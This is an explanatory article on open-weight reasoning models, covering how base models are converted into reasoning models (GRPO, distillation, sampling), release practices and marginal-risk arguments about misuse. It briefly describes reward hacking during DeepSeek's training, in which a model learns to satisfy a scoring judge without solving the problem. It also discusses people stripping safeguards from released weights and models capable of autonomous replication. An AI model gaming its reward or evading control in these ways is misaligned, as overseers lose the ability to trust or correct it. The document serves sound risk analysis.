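# Open-weight reasoning models and whether they add risk beyond their base models

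## Base models, reasoning models and open weights

An open-weight reasoning model is a language model that works through a problem in writing before it answers, and whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The Chinese company DeepSeek made the type famous in January 2025 with R1, which it built from V3, a model it had published a few weeks earlier. The two releases started a continuing debate about whether publishing a reasoning model adds any danger when its base model is already public. The answer depends on how developers make these models and what they publish.

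### What pretraining produces

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. It takes text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and returns a probability for each token that could come next.

Pretraining is the long first stage, in which the developer sets those numbers. A program feeds text to the model, checks how much probability the model gave to the token that came next, and adjusts the weights to raise that probability. The only objective is to lower the average of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over every position t in the text. Pretraining is expensive because of its scale. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which covers the company's two open-weight reasoning models, the text ran to trillions of tokens and the larger model took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips,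 or about 240 years on a single chip.

This training produces a base model. Its weights encode a great deal about facts, grammar and code, but the model only continues text. Suppose someone gives it the question "How many whole numbers from 1 to 99 are divisible by 3 or by 5, but not by both?" The model might answer, because many web pages with such a question go on to solve it. It might equally produce a second question, since exam papers list questions in a row, or a forum reply telling the poster to do their own homework. All of these are plausible continuations, and the training objective does not favour the helpful one.

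A user can get a base model to answer a question by supplying text whose natural continuation is an answer. The prompt that *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) gives for V3's base model describes a conversation in which a user asks a question and an assistant first thinks and then answers. The question follows, and the text stops where the assistant's reply would begin. At the start of reasoning training, the model scored 15.6% on the 2024 AIME, a US mathematics competition for strong high-school students. The base model could therefore already solve some competition problems, though not reliably.

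### Post-training and mid-training

Post-training is everything a developer does to a base model to make it useful. It often begins with example conversations in which people or other models have written good replies. The model trains on these with the same next-token objective as before. The developer may then have the model generate replies and reward the better ones. For R1, DeepSeek trained one scoring model on 66,000 pairs of better and worse replies, and another on 106,000 prompts with replies marked safe or unsafe.

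An instruction-tuned model has gone through post-training but has not learned to reason at length. It answers questions, follows directions and declines some requests. OpenAI used post-training to teach its two models to refuse requests for illicit advice. A base model has had no such training, but it can still lack dangerous knowledge if the developer removed that knowledge from the pretraining data, as OpenAI did when it filtered out hazardous biosecurity material.

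Many developers now add a stage called mid-training between pretraining and post-training, in which they train the model on selected data. This data often includes worked reasoning or records of AI agents using tools. Developers still commonly publish the result as a "base" model, so the term covers models with quite different training.

Alibaba's Qwen team describes Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base as "pre-trained only" and meant for fine-tuning, not for direct interaction. Yet the team also trained the special tokens that mark where a chat message starts and ends, to make later fine-tuning more efficient. Ordinary web pages do not contain those tokens, which suggests that the training data included some chat-formatted text. On the page of a sister model, Qwen3.5-9B-Base, a developer who wanted a clean starting point for research asked whether that model had already had some training towards behaving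 like an assistant. The question is reasonable because if a "base" model has trained on reasoning traces, it has already had some of the training that produces a reasoning model.

### What a reasoning model does differently

An instruction-tuned model answers the divisibility question in a line or two: there are 33 multiples of 3, 19 multiples of 5 and 6 multiples of both, so the answer is 33 + 19 − 6 = 46. This is wrong because the question excludes multiples of both, and subtracting the 6 only once still counts each of them once.

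A reasoning model writes a long draft first. The draft may arrive at the same 46, then return to the wording of the question, pick up "but not by both", take off another 6 and reach 40. It may go on to check the result by a different route. Each block of fifteen numbers contains six that qualify, there are six full blocks up to 90, and 93, 95, 96 and 99 make four more, which gives 40 again. Only then does the model state its answer. (The example is an invented one, and current models of either kind would probably get it right. On harder problems the difference is real.)

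The draft is called the model's chain of thought, or reasoning trace. DeepSeek published part of one from a partly trained version of R1-Zero, an experimental model that it trained directly from V3's base. Several lines into solving an equation with nested square roots, the model writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and starts over from the original equation. DeepSeek had not written examples of this for the model to copy. It rewarded correct final answers and a fixed layout, and the model began to reconsider its work during training.

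Longer drafts improve accuracy, at least on some problems. OpenAI's two models have low, medium and high reasoning settings, which change how much they write. On the 2024 AIME, without tools, the larger model scored 56.3% on low and 95.8% on high. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test that relies more on knowledge, the same change raised its score only from 85.9% to 90.0%. The drawback is the length of the drafts, which averaged more than 20,000 tokens per AIME problem for the smaller model.

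These settings also show that a "reasoning model" can be the same product as an ordinary chat model. DeepSeek's model card for V4, its 2026 generation, lists three modes for the same model: one that answers quickly without a draft, one that reasons, and one that reasons for as long as it usefully can. The risk argument depends on the difference between such a model and its base model.

### What an open-weight release contains

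The core of a release is a set of files holding the weights, which vary widely in size. OpenAI stores most of the weights of its larger model, gpt-oss-120b, at 4.25 bits each, so its 117 billion parameters fit into 60.8 gibibytes and the model runs on a single data-centre graphics chip. The smaller model takes 12.8 gibibytes and runs on machines with 16 gigabytes of memory. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, which would fill about 1,600 gigabytes at one byte each, and running it takes a powerful server.

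Developers release the weights with configuration files, a licence and usually some documentation. OpenAI chose the Apache 2.0 licence and DeepSeek chose MIT, both of which let people modify the model and use it commercially. Some developers release more, as Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, did with its Kimi K3 model in July 2026. It also published a technical report and parts of the software it uses to run models and agents, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure after shaking up* (2026).

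Open-weight releases almost never include the training data. This is why careful writers distinguish "open-weight" from "open-source". In *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) reserves "open-source" for models released with their data and code, such as OLMo from the American institute Ai2. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases and found that none supplied the account of its data required by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition. The distinction matters less for misuse than for science, because running a model or training it further requires the weights but not the original data.

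A company that sells access to a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers, where it can watch for abuse, close accounts, fix a fault for every user at once, or withdraw the model. It gives up these controls if it publishes the weights. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call such releases "one-directional" because a developer can open a closed model at any time but cannot reverse the decision. They add that the developer can no longer see what people do with the model, and that one person who removes the safeguards can pass the altered copy to everyone else. Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, produced the framework with Z.ai, which itself publishes some of the strongest open-weight models. When OpenAI released its own weights, it acknowledged that determined attackers could retrain the models to cause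 harm and that it would have no way to add protections or revoke access.

For the largest open models, though, Tse and colleagues expect the danger to come mainly from well-resourced groups, because running and retraining these models takes so much computing power and skill.

### Which versions developers publish

A developer that has trained a reasoning model holds at least two sets of weights, the base and the finished model, and can publish either or both.

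The argument started with DeepSeek, which published V3 and its base version in December 2024 and the reasoning model R1 in January 2025. Moonshot AI did the same over a longer period with Kimi K2, releasing the base and an instruction-tuned version in July 2025 and a reasoning version, K2 Thinking, that November. All three Kimi K2 versions are in Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K2* collection on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models.

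OpenAI's model card describes a pretraining stage and a post-training stage, but the company released only the post-trained weights of gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Anyone who wants to build on them has to start from models already trained to reason and to refuse some requests.

Developers now rarely release a base model alone. Meta did so with its first LLaMA in February 2023, and people outside the company trained their own chat versions of it. None of the major 2025 and 2026 releases described here was intentionally base-only, but a similar situation arises temporarily whenever the base model comes out before the reasoning version. Anyone could download Kimi K2's base model for about four months in 2025 before an official reasoning version existed, and for V3 the gap lasted weeks. The argument about base models matters in practice during these gaps, because a would-be misuser who wants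 reasoning has to add it to the model or wait.

As of late 2026, DeepSeek is the only one of four leading developers with a clearly public base model for a 2026 flagship. In May 2026, its Hugging Face collection offered both sizes of V4, each with its base. Alibaba published bases for smaller Qwen3.5 models, but the page for its much larger August flagship, Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, offers the post-trained weights. Moonshot AI may have changed its practice. Two days before the release of Kimi K3, the *Kimi-K3* (2026) page listed a single planned download, with no base version. Z.ai's download list for *GLM-5* begins with the finished GLM-5.2 and a compressed copy of it. Base models could be posted separately in any of the last three cases, so this is weak evidence of a trend away from publishing them.

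Demand may be part of the explanation. Hugging Face's counters in May 2026 showed about 11,400 downloads of V4-Pro's base model and 2.97 million of the finished V4-Pro, about 260 times as many. Most people want a model that can answer their questions. The few thousand who download the base model presumably include most of those who intend to do serious training themselves.

### How far open models trail closed ones

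Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on 3 December 2026 the strongest open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched the best closed model publicly available 93 days earlier. The strongest American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI (*Open-weight models*) put the average lag at four months in May 2026, using an index that combines many tests, and in October found a lag of six to seven months for cyber capabilities. Both comparisons leave out models that closed labs have built but not released, so the full gap is probably larger.

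## The argument that releasing a base model releases its reasoning version

Soon after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a blog on AI, tried to work out in *On DeepSeek's r1* what it had cost the company to turn V3 into R1. DeepSeek had not given a figure, so he adopted an estimate from Anthropic's model Claude of two or three million dollars for computing. He thought doing the same to a model like Claude Sonnet might cost two to four times as much, which is still very little for a large company or a government.

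From this he drew a general rule, which he wrote as B→R. If a base model B exists, a wide range of organisations can "quickly and cheaply" make its reasoning version R. A developer who publishes the weights of B has therefore, in effect, published R as well. This R will also lack safeguards, because in his view anyone with the weights can easily train the refusals away.

Zvi hedged this more than the formula suggests. He wrote only that to release V3 is "mostly" to release R1, and he was looking "a year or two in the future", a period that ends in January 2027. He also assumed that R1 itself would be available to help train the next model. He set aside "a few implementation details they held back", but elsewhere he quoted a commentator who had noticed a large gap of this kind. DeepSeek's paper contained almost nothing about its reinforcement learning environments, the practice problems and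 automatic checks that the model trained on.

Because the rule relies on R1, it fits base models published after R1 much better than it fits V3. When V3 came out in December 2024, nobody outside DeepSeek had R1 to learn from or the paper describing how DeepSeek made it. Outsiders got both when DeepSeek released R1. Clark (2025) reported in *Import AI 399* that within weeks the startup Prime Intellect had used R1 to produce a free dataset of 1.4 million reasoning examples. The rule cannot show that R1 added nothing, since R1 helped make conversion easier. Zvi's wording allows for this, because he dated the rule "from this point on".

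### Abilities that come out after release

A version of the argument predates R1. Nesov (2024) made it in *OpenAI o1, Llama 4, and AlphaZero of LLMs*, days after OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. The best open models of the day, such as Meta's Llama-3-405B, did not seem capable of dangerous reasoning, but Nesov pointed out that o1 showed further training could get long and useful reasoning out of a model at about the same level. An open model published without that training would have what Nesov called an "overhang", meaning abilities that nobody had seen yet and that somebody could bring out later.

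Nesov feared that a developer would test a new base model, perhaps with outside evaluators, and find little danger because none of them could give it o1-style training. The developer would then publish the weights. A few months later the training method would become common knowledge, and the model would cross danger thresholds that it had seemed to fall well short of. Nesov was unsure how easily others could copy o1. If it had needed a lot of human labelling, they would struggle unless reasoning traces leaked in large quantities. R1 removed much of that doubt four months later, since it came with a described method and a chain of thought that anyone could read.

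Llama-3-405B, which Meta released in July 2024, is a better example than Llama 4, the model Nesov had in mind. R1 appeared before Llama 4, so by the time Llama 4 came out, anyone could see what reasoning training might do to a new base model. In 2025, a commenter on *We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, noted that people could now turn Llama-3-405B into a reasoning model very cheaply by training it on the thousand reasoning traces that the s1 project had published that February. Nobody could have done this when Meta released the model.

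The evidence for this example is indirect. According to Simon Willison's blog, the s1 team trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct for about six dollars. That model has less than a tenth of the parameters of Llama-3-405B, and Alibaba had already tuned it to follow instructions. The same traces would plausibly work on the larger model, but s1 did not show this.

The commenter concluded that regulators should gauge how far AI has spread by the perplexity and training compute of open models, and should ignore what people can currently get those models to do. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss that pretraining minimises:

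perplexity = exp( −(1/T) · Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) )

where T is the number of tokens in the test text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is on average as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. Lower is better. Perplexity and training compute both describe the strength of what pretraining produced, and neither changes when someone invents a better way to use the model.

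The point about timing seems right. Publication is permanent and methods improve, so a test on the day of release shows only the minimum a model can do. The proposed measures, perplexity and training compute, are weaker. Another commenter replied that policymakers would never accept perplexity, and that a limit on training compute would come too late for Llama 3. This commenter preferred a ban on releasing models capable of full autonomous replication and adaptation, which roughly means copying themselves to new machines and keeping themselves running without human help. The measures also have a technical problem, because perplexity is an average over whatever text the tester chooses, and training compute doesn't reflect what the training text was about. For example, OpenAI filtered hazardous biosecurity material from the data for its open models, which would not change the compute figure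 and would hardly affect perplexity on ordinary text.

Tse and colleagues propose judging an open-weight model by the most capability that a well-resourced group could extract from it through fine-tuning. This would reveal many of the model's latent capabilities, but in July 2024 it would still have missed those that reasoning training brings out, because testers can only apply the methods they know.

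Written assessments go out of date in the same way. The 96 experts behind the first international review of AI safety science, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), finished writing on 5 December 2024. Before it appeared in January, OpenAI reported much stronger results from a new reasoning model, o3, and DeepSeek released R1. Bengio, the chair, added a note asking readers to bear in mind that AI had gained capabilities since the experts wrote their risk assessments.

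Hidden abilities matter less, though, if a better open model arrives before anyone brings them out. The commenter accepted this for Llama-3-405B. R1 was open and much cheaper to run, so few people had a reason to turn the older model into a reasoning model.

### The premises

Zvi's rule and the point about hidden abilities combine into an argument with four premises:

1. The base model already holds the abilities that its reasoning version shows, or can acquire them through further training.
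2. That further training, the conversion, is cheap.
3. The method is public.
4. People who would misuse a reasoning model can convert the base model, and will.

If all of these are true, then publishing the reasoning version adds little danger to a world that already has the base model.

The premises depend on each other. If reasoning training mostly brings out what the base model already has, a small amount should be enough, and it will be cheap. If the training has to build new abilities, it will take more computing and more practice problems, and the details that developers don't publish will matter more. Whether the training is cheap also depends on who is paying, since a state can easily afford two million dollars but almost no individual can.

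The premise about people gets the least attention, perhaps because machine learning experiments provide so little evidence about it. Zvi himself gave a reason to doubt it. The writer Patrick McKenzie had suggested that if a strong model takes about a hundred engineers and tens of millions of dollars, ten thousand companies could draw up a plan to build one. Zvi answered that at least 9,900 of them shouldn't try, because the work needs the right engineers. They were discussing building whole models. Converting a base model into a reasoning model is a smaller job, but it also requires skilled people.

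However, a misuser need not convert the base model themselves. Tse and colleagues sort potential users into ordinary people who run what they download, skilled developers with one machine, professional teams, and organisations with resources like those of the original developer. If anyone in the more skilled groups posts a converted model, everyone else can use it, just as they can use a posted copy stripped of its safeguards. Whoever posts it may have no bad intentions, and could be a hobbyist or a university group that wants an open reasoning model.

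### Reassurance or warning

The argument is, in effect, that releasing a base model is about as dangerous as releasing its reasoning version. It doesn't establish how dangerous either release is, so people with opposite views on open weights can both use it.

Someone who wants to publish a reasoning model can argue that its base model is already public and nothing terrible has followed, so the reasoning version should be fine too. Zvi instead started from the harm a reasoning model might do in the wrong hands, and inferred that developers should worry about publishing any weights, including those of base models. He thought the only known protection was that models up to and including R1 were not yet capable enough to cause the worst harms.

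Both uses are valid, and which one applies depends on what the developer has already published. If the base model is public, the decision whether to release the reasoning version matters less, and the decision to release the base model mattered more than it seemed at the time. If neither is public, the developer has to assess the base model as though it could already reason.

A developer cannot consistently judge a base model only by what it can do as released, then treat its reasoning version as something the base release already made available. Suppose a company publishes a base model, arguing that it only continues text and scores badly on tests of dangerous skills. Three months later it publishes the reasoning version, arguing that anyone could have made it from the base. Each step sounds reasonable, but nobody has examined the danger of the model's reasoning.

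### Marginal risk and its baselines

Researchers on open models call the quantity at issue marginal risk. It is the difference a release makes:

marginal risk = risk with the release − risk without it

The idea is appealing because withholding a model that explains how to pick a lock does not make homes safer if every public library has a book that explains it better.

Most people cite the framework in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024). Its six steps, listed in the workshop proceedings *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), are to specify the threat, assess the risk that exists without open models, assess existing defences, gather evidence of the marginal risk the release adds, estimate how hard that added risk is to defend against, and state the uncertainties and assumptions. When Kapoor and colleagues applied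 the framework to existing research on misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, they found too little evidence to say how large the marginal risk was. They attributed some of the disagreement in the field to studies covering different steps under different assumptions.

The answer depends on what "without it" means. An earlier policy brief, which the proceedings also describe, offered two comparisons, one with closed models and one with earlier technologies. For a reasoning model, three baselines are worth separating.

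If no open-weight models were available, a would-be misuser would still have search engines, textbooks and closed models. In January 2025 the closed models included o1, which ran only on OpenAI's servers. Compared with that baseline, R1 changed the situation a great deal, because people could use its somewhat weaker reasoning without anyone monitoring them.

If **the model's own base is open**, the misuser can also try converting it into a reasoning model. B→R concerns this comparison, and if the four premises hold, the difference is close to zero.

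When the baseline is **rival open reasoning models**, the added risk depends on how far the new model exceeds the best one that people can already download. In January 2025 R1 had no open rival of similar strength, so this baseline barely supports the claim that R1 added little risk. A reasoning model published in December 2026 that is weaker than Kimi K3.1 Pro probably adds very little risk, whether or not anyone could have turned its base model into a reasoning model.

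The first two baselines are linked by simple arithmetic. Write ∅ for a world with nothing open, B for one with the base model and B+R for one with both:

risk(B+R) − risk(∅) = [risk(B) − risk(∅)] + [risk(B+R) − risk(B)]

The left side is the total risk the developer has added. On the right, the first bracket is the base release's share and the second is the reasoning release's share. If the base model is easy to convert into a reasoning model, risk shifts from the second bracket to the first, but the total stays the same. Showing that R adds little risk beyond B therefore doesn't show that the two releases together are safe.

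### When the baseline keeps rising

The comparison with rivals has a well-known weakness, because each published model becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose a regulator blocks any release that raises some risk by more than 5%, and every new model raises it by 2%. The regulator never blocks anything, and after 35 releases the risk has doubled. Tse and colleagues, citing the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, also warn that small increases can add up to a large one even when every release looks acceptable.

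The problem is worse when releases come close together. If two companies are about to publish equally strong models on the same day, each can truthfully say that its own release changes nothing, because the other model will be available anyway, even though the two releases together change a great deal. A company with the strongest open model may not be alone for long. The research firm SemiAnalysis found that the time open models take to catch up with a generation's first closed model has halved with each generation.

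Defenders of marginal risk can answer that it is still the right measure for a developer deciding whether to release a model. If an equally dangerous model is already on thousands of hard drives, holding back another one prevents no harm and gives up whatever good it would have done. People who worry about open models also accept this limit on restraint. *We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models* argues that one company's continued releases are enough to cancel most of the benefit of everyone else's restraint.

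That answer works for a single release but not as a general policy, because a policy also affects the future baseline. The usual fix is to keep the marginal comparison and add a fixed limit. Tse and colleagues want developers to suspend a release that crosses set danger thresholds, and to review periodically whether the cumulative trend calls for a different threshold. Anthropic has endorsed such a limit in general terms. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, the company did not sign a recent open letter in favour of open weights, and instead supported open models "that don't have dangerous capabilities". The same article reports that the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. A fixed limit is most useful just before that happens, because once one developer crosses it, every later developer can point to that release as the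 baseline.

### A worked example

Some invented numbers show how much the conclusion depends on the premise about people. Suppose 100 would-be misusers could run a finished reasoning model and have plans that need one. The base model is already public, but only ten of them could convert it into a reasoning model, which would take them six months. How much risk would publishing the reasoning version add over the next two years?

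With the release, all 100 have a reasoning model for 24 months, which is 2,400 person-months of access. Without it, ten people have one for the last 18 months, or 180 person-months. The release adds the other 2,220, about 93% of the total. In general, if a fraction c of the group gets a converted model after a delay of d months, then over T months the release adds this share of the access:

share added = 1 − c · (1 − d/T)

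Changing the assumptions moves the answer across most of the possible range.

| Without the reasoning release | Access people would have anyway (person-months) | Access the release adds | Share added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 convert the base after six months | 180 | 2,220 | 93% |
| 90 convert the base after one month | 2,070 | 330 | 14% |
| One person converts it after six months and posts it for all | 1,800 | 600 | 25% |
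| A rival publishes an equally good reasoning model after two months | 2,200 | 200 | 8% |

In the first row the reassuring use of B→R fails badly, even though a tenth of the group can do the conversion. In the third row it does much better, and the number of people with the skill hardly matters, because one person can post a converted model for the others, provided that they find it and it works. What matters then is how long it takes before someone posts a good conversion. The third row also supports the warning, since the base release alone now accounts for 1,800 of the 2,400 person-months.

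The conversion's quality also matters. If the posted conversion is only half as useful for misuse as the developer's own reasoning model, its 1,800 person-months count as 900, and the official release adds about 63% of the total instead of 25%.

The result also depends on the assumption that all misusers are equally dangerous. In the first row, if each of the ten who can convert the base model would do 20 times as much harm as each of the other 90, the ten would account for about 69% of the potential harm. The release would then add about 48% of the potential harm, down from 93%. This fits the view of Tse and colleagues that the largest models are mainly a danger in the hands of well-resourced groups, which are also the most likely to manage without an official release.

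The starting figure of 100 is uncertain, because many people lack the hardware to run a large reasoning model. Two commenters on the LessWrong essay disagreed about how much this matters. One noted that open weights give weaker groups access to a model but not the computing power to run it on a large scale. The other replied that someone who only wants clear instructions for a weapon, and some help with laboratory mistakes, needs a trivial amount of computing power. Far fewer than 100 people in the example could carry out a plan that requires thousands of AI agents working for weeks, and most of those who could would probably have the means to convert the base model too.

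## How a base model is turned into a reasoning model

The methods for turning a base model into a reasoning model differ in how much computing they take and what materials they require. Reinforcement learning takes a lot of computing and requires problems with checkable answers. Training on reasoning traces takes far less computing, but it requires an existing reasoning model to generate the traces. Another method leaves the weights unchanged and changes how outputs are sampled from the base model. It requires no training data, but so far it works mainly on easier problems.

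### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model attempts problems and is rewarded when its answer passes an automatic check. The developer supplies a base model, a large collection of problems and the checks. A program compares the model's final answer to a mathematics problem with the known one, or runs the model's code on test cases for a programming problem. Nobody needs to write out a solution, and the reward does not depend on how the model reached its answer.

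The algorithm in *DeepSeek-R1* is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. For each question q, the model writes a group of G answers, o₁ to o_G, and each answer oᵢ earns a reward rᵢ. The algorithm then calculates how much better or worse each answer did than its group as a whole. This number is the answer's advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

Suppose a model makes four attempts at the earlier question about multiples of 3 and 5, and answers 40, 46, 46 and 52. Only 40 is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is 0.433. The correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about 1.73, and each wrong answer has −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58.

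Training makes the correct answer more probable and the wrong ones less probable. Formally, it adjusts the weights θ to increase this quantity, averaged over questions:

J(θ) = (1/G) · Σᵢ [ min( ρᵢ · Aᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Aᵢ ) − β · D_KL ]

The ratio ρᵢ is the probability that the updated model gives to answer oᵢ, divided by the probability the answer had when it was generated. A ratio of 1.2 means the answer has become 20% more likely. The clip function stops the objective from rewarding changes beyond a limit set by ε, so that one lucky answer cannot change the model too much. D_KL measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy of itself, and β sets the penalty for drifting.

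The advantage applies to the whole answer, so a pointless detour in a correct answer also becomes more likely. This effect averages out over many problems, because useful steps appear more often in correct answers than in wrong ones.

GRPO is simpler than proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the older algorithm that many developers used. PPO trains a second model, usually about as large as the first, to predict the eventual reward from a partly written answer, which is hard when a reasoning model may later retract what it has written. When DeepSeek compared the two algorithms on mathematics problems with a small model, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at its usual settings but came close after careful tuning. An outsider using GRPO therefore has one fewer large model to run and fewer settings to get right.

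The advantage formula also shows when RLVR fails. If all four answers are wrong, every reward is 0 and so is the mean, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing about the problem. The same happens if all four are right. In both cases the standard deviation is also 0, so programs typically add a tiny number to it to avoid dividing by zero.

The base model must therefore solve a problem occasionally before RLVR can make it solve the problem reliably. DeepSeek used groups of 16. If the model has a 15.6% chance of success on each attempt, about 93% of groups contain at least one correct answer. At a 1% chance the figure is 15%, and at 0.1% it is below 2%. Developers can sample more answers or start with easier problems, but a weak base model makes all of this slower. (Researchers dispute whether RLVR adds any ability beyond making such occasional successes frequent.)

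### The R1-Zero run

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with GRPO alone, giving the model no example solutions. Fixed rules rewarded correct answers and correct formatting, with equal weight. DeepSeek decided against using a trained model to judge the reasoning because long training runs tend to lead to reward hacking, in which the model being trained learns to score well with such a judge without solving the problem.

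Each training step used 32 questions and 16 answers to each, so the 10,400-step run produced about 5.3 million answers. R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It reached 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common of several answers to each problem. The answers also grew longer, although the reward did not favor longer answers. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and length jumped.

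The problems came from fields where answers are easy to check. The training data for the R1 models included 26,000 mathematics problems, 17,000 programming-competition problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it could not easily tell whether they were correct. It also did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because running the tests took too long, and R1 was not much better than V3 at it. Writing is even harder to check because there is no rule for separating good essays from bad ones.

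### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in the same chain of thought, its reasoning was hard to read, and it followed instructions poorly. DeepSeek started again from V3's base model and made R1 in four stages.

R1's training began with a few thousand example reasoning traces, known as cold-start data. R1-Zero generated the traces, DeepSeek kept the ones that were correct and readable, and people and V3 rewrote those in a more conversational style. DeepSeek trained the model on these examples, then ran a round of reinforcement learning like R1-Zero's, with an extra reward for staying in one language. The partly trained model then generated about 600,000 correct reasoning examples. DeepSeek combined these with about 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other tasks for another round of supervised training.

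In the last stage, DeepSeek used reinforcement learning on a mix of reasoning problems and ordinary requests, with trained models scoring responses for helpfulness and harmlessness. It used those scores only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because using them for longer led to reward hacking.

| Model | AIME 2024 (mathematics) | IF-Eval (following instructions) | AlpacaEval 2.0 (general helpfulness) | Aider-Polyglot (editing code) |
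| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 46.6 | 24.7 | 12.2 |
| After the cold start | 59.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 | 6.7 |
| After reinforcement learning | 74.0 | 72.0 | 55.8 | 25.6 |
| After 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 78.1 | 62.1 | 44.8 |
| R1 | 79.8 | 83.3 | 87.6 | 53.3 |

The cold start lowered the model's AIME score by 19 points, which the later stages recovered. After all four stages, R1 was only two points ahead of R1-Zero on that test. R1-Zero scored higher on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, with 75.8% against R1's 71.5%. Someone who only wanted a model that solves hard problems with short answers could have stopped at R1-Zero, which took one stage and no example solutions. But R1-Zero was nearly useless at code editing, while R1 scored 53.3%, largely because of the stages that take more work to copy. In the argument about base models, "the reasoning version" can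 therefore mean something fairly easy to make or something much harder, depending on what the user needs it for.

### Training on reasoning traces

A much quicker method is to collect questions, have an existing reasoning model write out its reasoning and answer to each, and train the base model on the results with the usual next-token objective.

The best-known demonstration is *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The team gathered 59,029 questions from 16 sources, mostly mathematics but also science olympiads, the probability section of Stanford's PhD qualifying exams and brain-teasers from interviews for trading jobs. They generated the reasoning traces with a version of Google's Gemini that shows its reasoning, then cut the collection down to 1,000 questions.

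They started by dropping questions with technical errors or bad formatting, which left 51,581. They then dropped every question that either of two existing Qwen models could already solve, which left 24,496. To make the final selection varied, they sorted the questions by subject, picked subjects at random, and chose a question from each, favoring longer traces. They took 384 of the final 1,000 questions from sources they already trusted, without applying the later filters. Only 53.6% of the final traces were correct by their own automatic grading, but they kept the wrong ones because they wanted the model to learn how to reason.

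Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, and the model's AIME 2024 score rose from 26.7% to 50.0%. The team then added budget forcing, which is applied while the model is answering. When the model is about to end its reasoning, the program blocks the end marker and inserts "Wait". The model then keeps reasoning, and often checks its work and finds a mistake. This raised the score to 56.7%. The gains stopped after about six insertions, and blocking the marker too often can send the model into repetitive loops.

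That test has only 30 problems, so the scores correspond to 8, 15 and 17 correct answers. Training had a large effect, but budget forcing added only two correct answers. When the team replaced "Wait" with "Hmm" or "Alternatively", the AIME score did not change.

The choice of examples mattered more. A model trained on 1,000 examples picked at random from the filtered collection scored 36.7%, and one trained on 1,000 picked only for variety scored 26.7%, no better than the model they started from. Training on all 59,000 gave 53.3%, compared with 50.0% for the chosen 1,000 under the same conditions, but the test had so few problems that this difference could easily be chance. Training on the full set took 394 chip-hours instead of 7.

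However, s1 is incomplete evidence about base models, because the team started from an instruction-tuned model. That model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, could already solve 84% of the problems in MATH-500, an easier mathematics test. The experiment shows that a good instruction-tuned model needs little more training to become a reasoning model. A base model would also need some of Alibaba's instruction tuning, although R1-Zero suggests that this tuning is not essential for mathematics.

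The method also requires a teacher, a reasoning model that displays its reasoning so that it can be copied. A thousand examples may be too few to match the teacher or its rivals. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter model, trained on 800,000 examples from R1's pipeline, scored 72.6% on the same AIME. Muennighoff and colleagues leave open whether 1,000 examples could be enough to reach that level.

### Better answers without training

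If reasoning training mostly makes a model prefer good answers that it could already produce, then a better way of sampling might find the same answers without further training. Karan and Du (2025) tested this idea in *Reasoning with Sampling*. Because models trained with reinforcement learning tend to write text to which the base model already gives a high probability, they looked for a way to sample high-probability answers from the base model directly.

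One method samples from what is called the power distribution, which is proportional to p(x)^α, where p(x) is the base model's probability for a complete text x and α = 4. This exaggerates the differences between probabilities, so a text that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

Sampling from the power distribution differs from lowering the temperature, a common setting that makes a model favour its likeliest next token. Suppose a solution can open in two ways. The first opening has one good continuation, giving a complete text with a probability of 40%. The second has two mediocre continuations, giving complete texts with a probability of 30% each. Ordinary sampling produces the second opening 60% of the time. Lowering the temperature by a factor of four raises this to about 84%, because the result depends only on each opening's total probability. The power distribution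 with an exponent of four takes into account what follows each opening by weighting complete texts, 0.4⁴ against 0.3⁴ + 0.3⁴, so sampling from it produces the first opening about 61% of the time.

Computing the power distribution exactly is infeasible because it would require summing over every possible text, so Karan and Du approximate it with Metropolis–Hastings, a standard statistical method. The model first writes a block of 192 tokens. The program then picks a random position in the text so far and has the model rewrite everything from there to the end of the block. It accepts the new version with a probability that depends on how likely each version is under the model, with a correction for how likely the model is to propose each one from the other. After ten such attempts, the program moves on to the next block.

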